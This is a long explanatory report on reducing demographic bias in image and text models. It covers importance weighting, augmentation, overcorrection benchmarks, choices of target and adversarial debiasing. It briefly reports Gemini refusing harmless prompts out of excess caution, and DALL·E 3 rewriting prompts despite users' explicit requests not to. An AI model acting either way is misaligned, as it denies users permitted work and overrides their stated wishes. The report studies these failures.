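Photographs have thousands of pixels, so a classifier can usually find some difference between a small reference set and a large biased one. Kim and colleagues inspected the weights for FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, using a biased set that was 80% women and a balanced reference set an eighth of its size. If the sets differed only in gender, the right weights would be 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men. The classifier gave more than 75% of the biased images a weight below 0.01, so training with these weights effectively discards most of the data.

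Their solution makes use of the noise that diffusion training adds to images anyway. Under heavy noise, photographs from the two sets look much alike, so the sets overlap and the classifier's estimates improve. Kim and colleagues train one classifier across all noise levels t and calculate a separate weight at each:

w_t(x) = p_ref,t(x) / p_bias,t(x)

The weights are called time-dependent because t counts time in the noising process. On a toy data set of two clusters, the total estimation error with these weights was 39% of the error with fixed weights.

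The weights also serve a second purpose. A diffusion model learns, for each noisy image, the direction in which images become more probable. The biased data give the wrong direction, and the weights supply the difference:

∇ log p_ref,t(x) = ∇ log p_bias,t(x) + ∇ log w_t(x)

The method multiplies the loss by w_t and also shifts the training target by the last term. The FFHQ results are Fréchet Inception Distances from the full balanced collection. These distances increase when group shares are skewed or images are poor. The percentages in brackets are the reference set's size relative to the biased set.

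| Training method | 80% women (1.25%) | 80% women (12.5%) | 90% women (1.25%) | 90% women (12.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set only | 12.69 | 6.22 | 12.69 | 6.22 |
| Both sets, no correction | 7.29 | 4.88 | 8.59 | 5.75 |
| Fixed weights | 11.30 | 5.50 | 11.68 | 5.60 |
| Time-dependent weights | 7.10 | 4.49 | 8.06 | 4.83 |

Fixed weights did worse than no correction in three of the four settings, and much worse with the tiny reference set. Time-dependent weights did best in all four, but only slightly better than no correction with the tiny reference set.

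Most of the gain comes from the shifted target, so the name is a little misleading. Kim and colleagues tested the weights and the shift separately on CIFAR-10 with artificially unequal classes. With a reference set half the size of the biased one, the distance was 7.35 with neither, 7.28 with the weights alone, 4.14 with the shift alone and 4.06 with both. With a 5% reference set, the weights alone made the result slightly worse.

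### Swapped words and synthetic images

For text, the classic way to make new examples is counterfactual data augmentation. A program copies each sentence in the training data and swaps the gendered words in the copy, so "he is a surgeon" produces "she is a surgeon". Each occupation then appears equally often with both pronouns, and the added sentences are new to the model.

A word list doesn't record which facts depend on gender, so swapping gendered words turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth". Some men do give birth, but the augmented text would have as many men as women doing so. Swapping can also produce ungrammatical sentences, because "her" should become "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her book". If the program leaves names unchanged, a biography of a queen will pair her name with "he". In languages with grammatical gender, the adjectives and verbs around a swapped noun may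 also have to change.

Developers can avoid much of this by excluding passages about topics such as pregnancy, checking each word's grammatical role, and swapping first names along with pronouns. A capable language model can rewrite whole passages more naturally than a word list can, but it may also introduce its own stereotypes. For example, when changing the subject of a surgeon's biography from a man to a woman, it might add two children and remove a few years of experience.

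Synthetic images can be implausible in ways that only a specialist would notice. *FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates medical images to fill gaps in data on under-represented patients. The paper compares it with several others, including two that appear to be class-balanced and square-root re-sampling. One of these two produced a skin lesion with cartilage-like folds resembling an ear, and the other blurred the boundary between grey and white matter in a brain scan. Li and colleagues picked these examples to show the advantages of their system, so the examples don't establish how common such failures are.

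FairGen also re-samples, by combinations of disease and patient group, but adds a training term that encourages variety and a reward based on physicians' preferences. In blind comparisons, specialists judged whether the generated or the real image better matched the features of the disease. They chose the generated image in 85% of comparisons for skin images, 55% for chest X-rays and 25% for brain scans.

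A generator trained on scarce data also produces images that reflect the scarcity. Qin and colleagues added 50,000 generated images to the imbalanced CIFAR-100 data and trained a classifier on the result. Its recall, the share of each class that it recognized, rose from 0.39 to 0.44 with images from an ordinary diffusion model and to 0.47 with images from their own model. The same classifier reached 0.67 when trained on the original balanced photographs. These results come from a classifier, but they give some idea of how far synthetic images fall short of real ones.

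### Do the weights survive long training?

Importance weights can also stop working, at least in classifiers. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using importance weights that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images each network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had vanished for most of the weights. Networks trained with different importance weights agreed on 82% of test images, compared with 78% for networks that had the same importance weights but different random starting points.

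This happens because a large network can get every training example right. Once it does, there is no trade-off between cats and dogs for the importance weights to influence. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyzed the effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that a broad family of re-weighting methods ends up close to unweighted training in large models. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and reached the same conclusion.

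Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large network parameters restored some of the effect of re-weighting, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropping examples from one class still changed the predictions.

The finding probably doesn't carry over to an image generator that receives the prompt "CEO", because such a model can't get every example right. Under heavy noise, a picture could have come from many different training images, and the best the model can do is to predict an average of them. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give the formula for the prediction that minimizes the training loss. With importance weights added, it becomes:

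best prediction for y = Σ wᵢ kᵢ(y) xᵢ / Σ wᵢ kᵢ(y)

Here xᵢ is a training image and kᵢ(y) measures how easily noise could have turned xᵢ into y. The weights stay in the formula no matter how long training lasts. Consistent with this, re-weighting changed the group shares in Kim and colleagues' diffusion models, and *Importance Weighted Generative Networks* (2018) used a re-weighted loss to steer an older type of generator towards a target distribution.

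But the same formula describes a model that only reproduces its training images, each with a probability proportional to its weight. If a generator were trained on the balanced CEO set until it did this, half of its pictures would show women, but they would always be the same 100 women.

Weights by gender also cancel out if the prompt specifies a gender. Every image captioned "female CEO" would have the same weight of 5, so in the long run the weights would not change how the model portrays women.

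Re-weighting may or may not have a lasting effect on language models. After the words "the CEO said that", the training text sometimes continues with "he" and sometimes with "she". A model can't always predict the right pronoun from those words alone, so the weights should keep their effect. But if training repeats the same documents until the model can recognize each one from its opening lines, it can predict every pronoun correctly, and the effect of the weights may fade as it did for the cats and dogs.

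## When does a correction overshoot?

A correction can overshoot by going past its target, as when a model that should show equal numbers of men and women shows mostly women. It can also apply a target where the prompt or historical fact already determines what the image should show, such as by drawing a medieval pope as a woman. A smaller correction would fix the first error, but fixing the second requires a system that can identify which prompts should not be corrected.

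### One correction, four prompts

To balance the CEO set, each woman needs nine times the weight of each man. If women make up a share p of the pictures for some other prompt, the same weights change it to

new share = 9p / (9p + 1 − p)

Suppose a developer calculated weights that raise the share of women in pictures of one profession from 10% to 50%. If the developer then applied those weights to every picture of a person, a profession that was already at 50% women would end up at 90%.

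Calculating weights from the whole collection can correct too little. If a developer adds 1,000 pictures of nurses, 87% of them women, to the CEO set, women make up 970 of the 2,000 people. Because the combined collection is almost balanced, a single weight per gender would be close to 1 and both professions would stay skewed. The developer has to calculate the weights separately for each profession.

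Systems that edit prompts follow different arithmetic. Suppose a system adds the word "woman" to a fraction q of prompts and leaves the rest alone:

new share = q + (1 − q) · p

Balancing "CEO" this way takes q = 44%. Another system might name a gender in every prompt, choosing "man" or "woman" by coin toss.

| Prompt | Women before | After 9-to-1 weights | After adding "woman" to 44% of prompts | After a coin toss |
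|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A balanced profession | 50% | 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Nurse | 87% | 98% | 93% | 50% |
| Pope | 0% | 0% | 44% | 50% |

The figure for nurses is the US workforce share in Gupta and Brown's benchmark. The coin toss never passes an even split, but it makes half the popes women. Weights overshoot badly on the balanced profession and leave the popes alone, because nine times zero is still zero. (A trained network can combine things it learned separately, so in practice the zero is only approximate.)

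### Passing the target

DALL·E 3 seems to have gone well past an even split between women and men in one test. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* reports on 50 images for each of 30 professions, and DALL·E 3 drew more women than men in 28 of them. Women were 78% of its CEOs, 82% of its surgeons and 73% of its pilots. Two Stable Diffusion models drew only male CEOs, and Meta's Emu drew 98% men.

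OpenAI's system was rewriting the prompts. It turned "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a white coat. When the testers added an instruction not to modify the prompt, the system still rewrote it, describing a Middle Eastern man in his 40s. Rewriting probably explains part of the surplus of women, but perhaps not all of it, since DALL·E 3's images already leaned female before OpenAI tuned the rewriting.

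A later test gave almost the opposite result. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), DALL·E 3 drew men 86% of the time for prompts about individuals, such as "a doctor". The two tests used different prompts, and OpenAI may also have changed the system between them, so it would be unwise to treat either figure as DALL·E 3's overall bias.

Whether a model has overshot also depends on the target. Gupta and Brown found that the three older Stable Diffusion versions showed women as 12–20% of pilots. Women make up 9% of US pilots, so these models overshot a target based on the workforce but fell far short of equal shares for men and women.

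Most commercial models still err towards men. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested 13 of them in July 2025, using 75 prompts that named a profession but no gender. For male-dominated professions, 93% of the pictures showed men, compared with 81% of US workers. For mixed professions, 68% did, compared with 50%. Men were also overrepresented in female-dominated professions, at 22.5% of the pictures and 17% of workers. That pattern runs against the stereotype, although Contreras, who works for a company that sells such evaluations, says the models amplify stereotypes.

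Five of the 13 models, including Google's Imagen 4, came within four percentage points of an even split between men and women overall. The lowest share of men was 46.7%, so none of them favored women by much on average, though a model could still overshoot on particular professions.

### Gemini and the fixed answer

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people in early February 2024. Google paused the feature about three weeks later, after critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" over misleading images of historical figures (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The images included racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and female popes.

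Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to share one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

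The historical errors arose from how Google tuned the system to show a range of people. Raghavan does not say whether the tuning changed the model, the prompts or both. The errors have no known link to re-sampling, so the case is poor evidence against it.

Two years earlier, OpenAI had tried to define when such a correction should apply. In 2022 it added a system-level technique to DALL·E 2 to reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI said the technique applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The prompt "a pope" doesn't specify either, so a system that followed the rule literally would diversify popes as well as firefighters.

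In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were "12x more likely" to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The company gave no starting rate. If the figure is a ratio of probabilities, at most about 8% of answers were positive before the change, because the later share can't exceed 100%. The measure also can't detect overshooting, because a system that went far past the world's actual mix would score as well or better.

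Early versions of DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting had a related problem. According to OpenAI, they sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to non-human things. In testing, a second rewriting step raised the score on OpenAI's own test of ideal behaviour from 64.0 to as much as 77.1, but the company launched DALL·E 3 without that step because of the extra delay and complexity.

### How much history does diversity cost?

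Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, built a benchmark to measure how much diversity interventions reduce factual accuracy. Each of its 756 entries names a historical event and a group who took part, with 600 entries testing race and 156 testing gender. GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled the participants with the help of Wikipedia, and human checkers judged about 93% of a sample correct.

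The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw each group, with and without an extra instruction. One version asked for people from diverse racial or gender groups. The other added that anyone could have the role, irrespective of race or gender. A classifier then sorted the faces into seven racial groups or two genders. One of the main accuracy scores was

accuracy = (groups rightly shown + groups rightly absent) / all possible groups

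Suppose everyone in the real group was White, and the picture shows White, Black and East Asian people. The score is (1 + 4) / 7 = 71%, so even a badly wrong picture can score fairly high.

Wan and colleagues report that, in relative terms, the two instructions cut factual accuracy by 11.03% on average and increased the divergence from real levels of diversity by 181.66%. DALL·E 3's racial accuracy fell from 64.9% to 56.6% with one instruction and 56.4% with the other, or roughly six more wrong groups for every ten pictures. Stable Diffusion's fell from 63.7% to 58.6% and 60.8%, respectively.

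The larger headline number matches the average of DALL·E 3's four relative increases. It is less alarming than it looks because most of it comes from gender, where the divergence rose from a small base of 5.2 points to about 21. For race, the divergence rose from 19 points to between 28 and 31. The race figures seem safer to rely on, because one row of gender results is identical for the two models to the last decimal place, which is probably a copying error.

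DALL·E 3 already got many groups wrong without the extra instructions. OpenAI's automatic rewriting may have been diversifying these prompts too, in which case the benchmark measured the harm from adding a second correction to the first.

Looking up the facts first solved much of the problem. Wan and colleagues retrieved Wikipedia passages about the event, had a language model work out who took part, and added the answer to the image prompt. With the diversity instructions still in place, racial accuracy rose to 68.6% and 69.5%, higher than with no instruction. Telling the language model to think step by step, without looking anything up, brought racial accuracy back to roughly its starting level but did not restore gender accuracy. The language model could still plan a mixed group after correctly stating that only men took part in an event.

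### Testing for too little diversity as well

A test made up entirely of historical groups can't catch a model that draws every CEO as a man. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, therefore tested both errors with a benchmark called DivBench. It has 60 prompts: 20 that leave race and gender open, such as "farmer" and "CEO", 20 that fix gender, such as "nun" and "pope", and 20 that fix race, such as "samurai". They generated 100 images for each prompt and calculated two scores:

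precision = correct groups shown / all groups shown

recall = correct groups shown / all groups that belong

If every generated CEO is a man, precision for gender is 100% but recall is 50%. If the generated popes include women, recall is 100% and precision is 50%.

Nearly all the models had high precision and many had low recall, so they mostly showed too little diversity rather than too much. The exception was Adobe's Firefly, which had the best recall and the best combined score but also added diversity where the prompt ruled it out.

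Friedrich and colleagues then tried three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. One, a simplified form of Fair Diffusion, steered images towards random groups whatever the prompt, and it made the same kind of mistake as Firefly. The other two used a language model to identify which attributes the prompt left open. One then steered the image based on those attributes, and the other rewrote the prompt. Rewriting the prompt gave the best precision and recall.

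So a correction can reduce one error without increasing the other, at least on 60 prompts. But the benchmark's formulas measure which groups appear and not how often, so they would apparently give a perfect score to a model that drew 78% of CEOs as women. The benchmark also treats "male" as the only correct answer for "president of the United States", which suits a historical portrait better than a picture of a future president.

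### What developers report about current models

OpenAI's 2025 addendum is unusually informative on both errors. It compares DALL·E 3 with the image generation that the company built into GPT-4o.

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men in pictures of individuals | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that gave both men and women in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| People classed as White in pictures of individuals | 90% | 67% |
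| Match with expected attributes where history or the prompt fixes them | 92% | 97% |

The last row covers prompts such as "the founding fathers". GPT-4o was more varied on open prompts and more accurate on fixed ones, which agrees with DivBench's finding that the two goals are compatible.

The second row shows a skew that isn't visible in the first. If every prompt had a 79% chance of producing a man, about 99% of prompts would give at least one man and one woman in 20 tries, but only 46% did. For most prompts, GPT-4o drew the same gender all 20 times, and a correction that adjusted only the overall average could leave that pattern in place.

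OpenAI's newer *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) report how often the systems block content such as sexual or violent images, but give no results on representation or historical accuracy.

Two Google DeepMind model cards, *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), also advertise "historically accurate scenes" without a test of who appears in them. A Google DeepMind product page mentions evaluations of representation for Gemini 3 Pro Image but gives no results. The omission is surprising after the events of February 2024.

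### Language models that treat everyone the same

Text models can overshoot by ignoring differences that matter. Requiring a model to give the same answer whichever group a question mentions would prevent many stereotypes, but it would also make the model misstate laws that treat men and women differently. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classed 32 as rewarding models for ignoring group differences.

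They built eight new benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between groups. For example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. In the other half, the groups deserve the same answer. The two scores are

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

A is the number of correct distinctions the model draws between groups in the first half, and F is the number of wrong ones it draws in the second. A model with A = 600 and F = 200 scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero for difference awareness, though it could get a perfect score on many older benchmarks.

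The tests, run in late 2024, covered ten language models that are now old. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o were the fairest on existing benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

Debiasing prompts, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, lowered difference awareness in nearly every test. Some models that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation changed their answer to "neither" when the prompt told them to be fair. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness, but also led models to make more unwarranted distinctions. As with images, it is hard to know when the correction applies.

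Four of the eight benchmarks are about facts and four are about values. The value benchmarks include questions such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. A low score on these may reflect disagreement with the researchers' values rather than a failure to recognize a difference. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise against averaging the eight scores.

### Which target is right?

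Equal shares avoid carrying past barriers forward. Women's 31% share of US chief executive jobs partly reflects who had the chance to get them, and a picture of an imaginary CEO doesn't have to repeat that imbalance. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* argues that stereotyped pictures narrow people's ideas of who can succeed in a profession. Equal shares are also a simple target, at least for two groups. For race, the target depends on how many groups the designer recognizes. It is 14% each for the seven groups in Wan and colleagues' test, but 25% each for the four in DivBench.

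Someone illustrating an article about who runs American companies has good reason to prefer images that match real-world shares, because making half the executives women would suggest that the gender gap has closed. Labour statistics also provide a target that people with different politics can check, although the choice of statistic matters a lot. Gupta and Brown note that women are about 29% of US janitors and 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners, and they use a combined figure of 46% for "cleaner". It is just as unclear which population the images should match. OpenAI aimed to reflect the world's population in 2022, conceded in 2023 that DALL·E 3's defaults might not match any particular culture, and by 2025 hoped eventually to adapt images to the user's location.

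Historical accuracy matters most when the record is clear. A picture of the founding fathers as a racially mixed group is false, and it hides the fact that the new country excluded most people from power. But no historical record determines what an imaginary CEO should look like, and a theatre director may want a mixed cast for a play about the founders.

The US government requires historical accuracy in the large language models it buys. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) lists historical accuracy under truth-seeking and blames diversity, equity and inclusion for inaccurate outputs. The order's examples include AI models that altered historical facts,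 according to Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI*.

The order bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs. It allows exceptions for national security systems, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*. The budget office had 120 days to issue guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures, according to a summary on Mondaq. Neither of the order's principles specifies what share of outputs for the prompt "a CEO" should show women. Supporters of equal shares could also argue that leaving a skewed default in place is itself a judgment.

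The fourth view is that the user should decide, because users know what a picture is for. OpenAI's 2025 policy is to follow an explicit request even if the result is historically inaccurate. This seems right for the theatre director, and it would have helped the people who asked DALL·E 3 not to change their prompt.

Most people who type "a CEO" don't state a preference, however, so the system still needs a default unless it offers alternatives. Wang and colleagues point to Google Translate, which gives both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence with a gender-neutral pronoun. An image generator could similarly include both men and women in a set of four pictures, but if it returns only one, someone has to decide how likely it is to show each gender.

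## How does adversarial debiasing work, and what does it leave behind?

Adversarial debiasing trains the main model to keep a second network, the adversary, from predicting the protected attribute. It doesn't change the training examples or their weights. If even the best possible adversary could only guess the attribute, its input from the model would contain no information about it. Real adversaries are weaker, so a model can still encode the attribute even when the adversary used in training can't predict it.

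### One training step

Take a model that turns an input x into an internal representation h(x) and uses it to predict an answer y. Each training example also has a label z for the protected attribute. In every step, the adversary reads h(x), guesses z, and adjusts its own weights to lower its loss, L_adv. The main model then adjusts its weights to lower a combined loss:

L_task − λ · L_adv

The minus sign rewards the main model when the adversary does badly, and λ sets how much that reward counts relative to performance on the task. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained both networks at once with a gradient-reversal layer. This layer passes h(x) to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the training signal by −λ on its way back to the main model.

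Subtracting the adversary's loss does not guarantee that a step will hurt the adversary, because the task may pull harder in the other direction. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, added a term to prevent this. Write g for the gradient of the task loss and a for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the main model's weights. The model moves against the direction

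g − proj_a(g) − α · a

The first term lowers the task loss. The middle term removes the part of g that lies along a, so that learning the task can't help the adversary. The last term raises the adversary's loss, with a strength set by α.

Suppose the model has only two weights, with g = (1, 2), a = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. For a small step, the losses change as follows, in units of the step size.

| Update direction | Change in task loss | Change in adversary's loss |
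|---|---|---|
| g | −5 | −1 |
| g − α · a | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| g − proj_a(g) | −4 | 0 |
| Full rule | −3.5 | +0.5 |

With plain subtraction, the adversary still improves. The full rule makes it worse, and the task loss falls more slowly in return.

The adversary's inputs determine which type of fairness the training aims for. If the adversary receives only the model's prediction, the goal is demographic parity, which means that the predictions are statistically independent of the group. If it also receives the correct answer, the goal is equality of odds, which means that the model makes each kind of error at the same rate for every group.

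Zhang and colleagues proved that their method reaches the chosen goal if both networks converge and the adversary, though as accurate as it can be, does no better than guessing. The proof also assumes convex loss functions, which they admit most neural networks don't have.

In a test on a classifier that used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, adversarial debiasing lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5% and made the error rates for men and women nearly equal.

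| Error | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners classed as high | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners classed as low | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

In the second row, the gap closed almost entirely because the model began to miss more high-earning men. It still missed almost as many high-earning women as before. Zhang and colleagues also had to raise α gradually during training, and they warn that poor settings make training diverge quickly.

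### What an adversary does to a generator

An image generator might be trained on a combined set of CEO and nurse pictures in which 48.5% of the people are women. An adversary reads the model's representation of the prompt and predicts the gender of the person in the picture. If it can do no better than guess, "CEO" and "nurse" carry no information about gender, and both prompts produce 48.5% women.

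The near-even split is a lucky feature of the combined data, though it looks like a success. With the CEO pictures alone, which all have the same caption, the prompt gives the adversary no information, and the model keeps producing 10% women. This kind of adversary removes the link between gender and occupation without setting a target for either. It would also remove the effect of the word "female" in "female CEO", unless the designers made an exception.

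Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *FairGAN*, applied the idea to a generator of tabular data. The generator receives random noise and a sex, and produces the rest of a census record, including whether the person earns more than $50,000. One adversary tries to tell generated records from real ones. A second tries to guess the sex from the rest of the generated record. With ideal adversaries, the generator minimizes, up to a constant,

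2 · JSD(real, generated) + 2λ · JSD(generated men, generated women)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. Men and women differ in the census data, so the two terms can't both be zero, and the generator has to give up some realism for fairness.

The income gap below is the percentage of men who earn more than $50,000 minus the percentage of women who do, in percentage points. The last two columns describe a simple classifier that Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained on each data set without the sex column and tested on real records.

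| Training data | Income gap in the data | Gap in the classifier's predictions | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 19.9 | 17.8 | 84.7% |
| Ordinary generator | 18.0 | 17.1 | 83.6% |
| Generator with sex assigned at random | 0.3 | 15.8 | 83.4% |
| FairGAN | 4.1 | 4.6 | 82.2% |

Assigning sex at random makes the data look fair, but the other columns still contain the old pattern, and a classifier trained on them reproduces most of the gap. FairGAN changes those columns too, but its results varied a lot between runs, with a mean of 4.6 points and a standard deviation of 4.2.

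FairGAN's generated records still contained some information about sex. A linear classifier predicting sex from the other columns had an average error of 39% on them, compared with 15% on real records and 50% for random guessing. A more powerful classifier might have had a lower error.

A chatbot needs a more selective method, because some references to gender belong in its replies. In *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to separate acceptable gender features, such as "actress", from biased ones. They first collected sentences that mentioned one gender and removed any that were offensive, strongly emotional, or about careers or family. They then trained a network on the rest to split each sentence into two parts. The first part had to let a classifier identify the gender, and the second had to keep an adversary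 from identifying it.

They then trained the chatbot with the same two goals, so that its replies would reveal the gender under discussion only through the acceptable features. They tested it on 30,000 pairs of messages that differed only in their gendered words. These are the results for the version trained on Twitter conversations.

| Replies to messages about | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after |
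|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 17.5% | 22.3% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Positive | 12.2% | 4.6% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Negative | 0.37% | 1.87% | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 13.6 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 31.7 | 149.9 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

Most of the gaps nearly vanished, and only the one in positive replies remained statistically significant. But the chatbot closed several of them by avoiding the topic. It almost stopped mentioning careers to anyone, and positive replies about men fell by nearly three-quarters. Liu and colleagues report that the replies stayed about as relevant as before and became more varied, but they measured this with automatic scores that would not detect the lost content.

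The alternatives to adversarial debiasing had worse problems. Swapping gendered words in the training data raised the rate of offensive replies, and on Reddit conversations it widened the gap between men and women. Pushing paired words such as "he" and "she" together inside the model produced nearly identical replies for both genders.

The adversarial version depends on someone's judgment of which gender features are acceptable. The system counts "beautiful" and "handsome" as unbiased, and in one of the paper's examples, a message about a sick girl gets a reply about how beautiful she is.

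The separation was also incomplete, because a new classifier could still predict the gender from the supposedly gender-free part of a sentence 68% of the time on Twitter and 60% on Reddit. Liu and colleagues call this "just slightly higher than random guess", which seems to understate the Twitter figure if the two genders were about equally common.

### A fresh classifier can often recover the attribute

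Information about a protected attribute that someone can still recover from a model is called leakage. Elazar and Goldberg showed that the training adversary is a poor guide to it. They trained text classifiers on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, with an adversary trying to identify the author's race, gender or age. (Race here means a guess based on dialect and location.)

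With sentiment as the task and race as the protected attribute, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to 49%, which is chance level. A new classifier with the same design as the adversary, trained afterward on the frozen model's internal representations, predicted race with 56% accuracy, and with 59.7% accuracy on tweets that neither network had seen before.

| Task and attribute | Leakage without an adversary | Leakage with an adversary |
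|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed about half of the excess over chance in the first row and very little in the last two. A likely reason for the gap between the two classifiers is that the adversary trains on a representation that changes at every step, while the new classifier trains on a fixed one. The main model only has to change the representation before the adversary adapts to it. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, since the attribute also leaked from the examples used in training.

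Stronger adversaries reduced leakage, but not reliably. Five adversaries together cut the leakage of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%. With ten adversaries, or with λ set to 5, the main model could not learn the task. Larger adversaries reduced leakage for gender and age but not for race.

Adversarial debiasing can still remove bias that balancing the data leaves in place. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to name the objects in photographs of people. They then trained new classifiers to guess the person's gender from the list of objects, using either the correct labels or the model's predictions. They measured bias amplification as how much better gender could be guessed from the predictions than from labels with the same number of random errors.

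| Training data | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from predictions | Amplification (points) | Object recognition (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| Balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| Original, with adversary | 67.7% | 64.9% | 4.6 | 52.5 |
| Balanced, with adversary | 53.2% | 54.9% | 2.5 | 39.0 |

In the balanced set, each object appeared about equally often with men and with women. The labels then revealed almost nothing about gender, but the model's predictions still revealed it, and amplification did not fall. Wang and colleagues suspect that unlabelled features were the cause. For example, if children appear more often in pictures of women and also in pictures of cooking, a model can connect women with cooking even when the cooking labels are balanced.

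Re-weighting has the same limitation, because it can only balance attributes that someone has labelled or that a reference set captures. The adversary needs labels for gender but not for children. It halved the amplification and lowered the recognition score by about one point. Balancing lowered the score far more, mostly because it discarded almost three-quarters of the images.

These models are classifiers, and no comparable test shows whether an image generator trained on balanced data would keep its hidden associations. It seems likely that it would, since a generator has to learn far more about each picture than which objects it contains.

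### Several adversaries that look for different things

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, offered an explanation for the weak results of multiple adversaries: they all learn to look for the same clues. They added a penalty for overlap between each pair of adversaries:

penalty = λ_diff · Σ ‖Hᵢᵀ Hⱼ‖², summed over all pairs i ≠ j

Hᵢ is the internal representation that adversary i computes from the main model's state. The penalty is lowest when these representations are orthogonal, so each adversary has to identify the attribute in a different way.

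They tested this on tweets, with sentiment as the task and race as the attribute. In the training data, 80% of one group's tweets were happy and 80% of the other's were sad. The test data had equal shares of happy and sad tweets for each group. The true-positive gap is the difference between groups in how often the classifier recognizes a positive example.

| Method | Task accuracy | True-positive gap (points) | Race guessed from hidden layer | Race guessed from output |
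|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Several adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Several, made to differ | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |
| Null-space projection | 68.5% | 25.1 | 66.6% | 66.2% |

Using several adversaries that differed from one another, instead of one, cut the gap by about a third and made the results vary less from run to run. Accuracy also rose, because using race to predict sentiment did not work on the balanced test data.

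However, race was still almost as easy to predict from the hidden layer as before. Han and colleagues partly attribute this to the pretrained network underneath, which they kept frozen. Null-space projection, which removes the directions that a linear classifier uses to identify race, erased much more of this information from the hidden layer but left a larger gap in the treatment of the two groups, so removing more information about an attribute does not guarantee more equal treatment.

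Leakage from the hidden layer matters if other people will reuse the model's representations, or if privacy is the aim. Leakage from the output matters more when someone sees only the classifier's answers. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, argue that adversarial debiasing protects people in that situation because it makes the predictions for different groups hard to tell apart. The last column of Han and colleagues' results partly supports this, but the 61% there is still well above chance.

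### The cost of equal predictions

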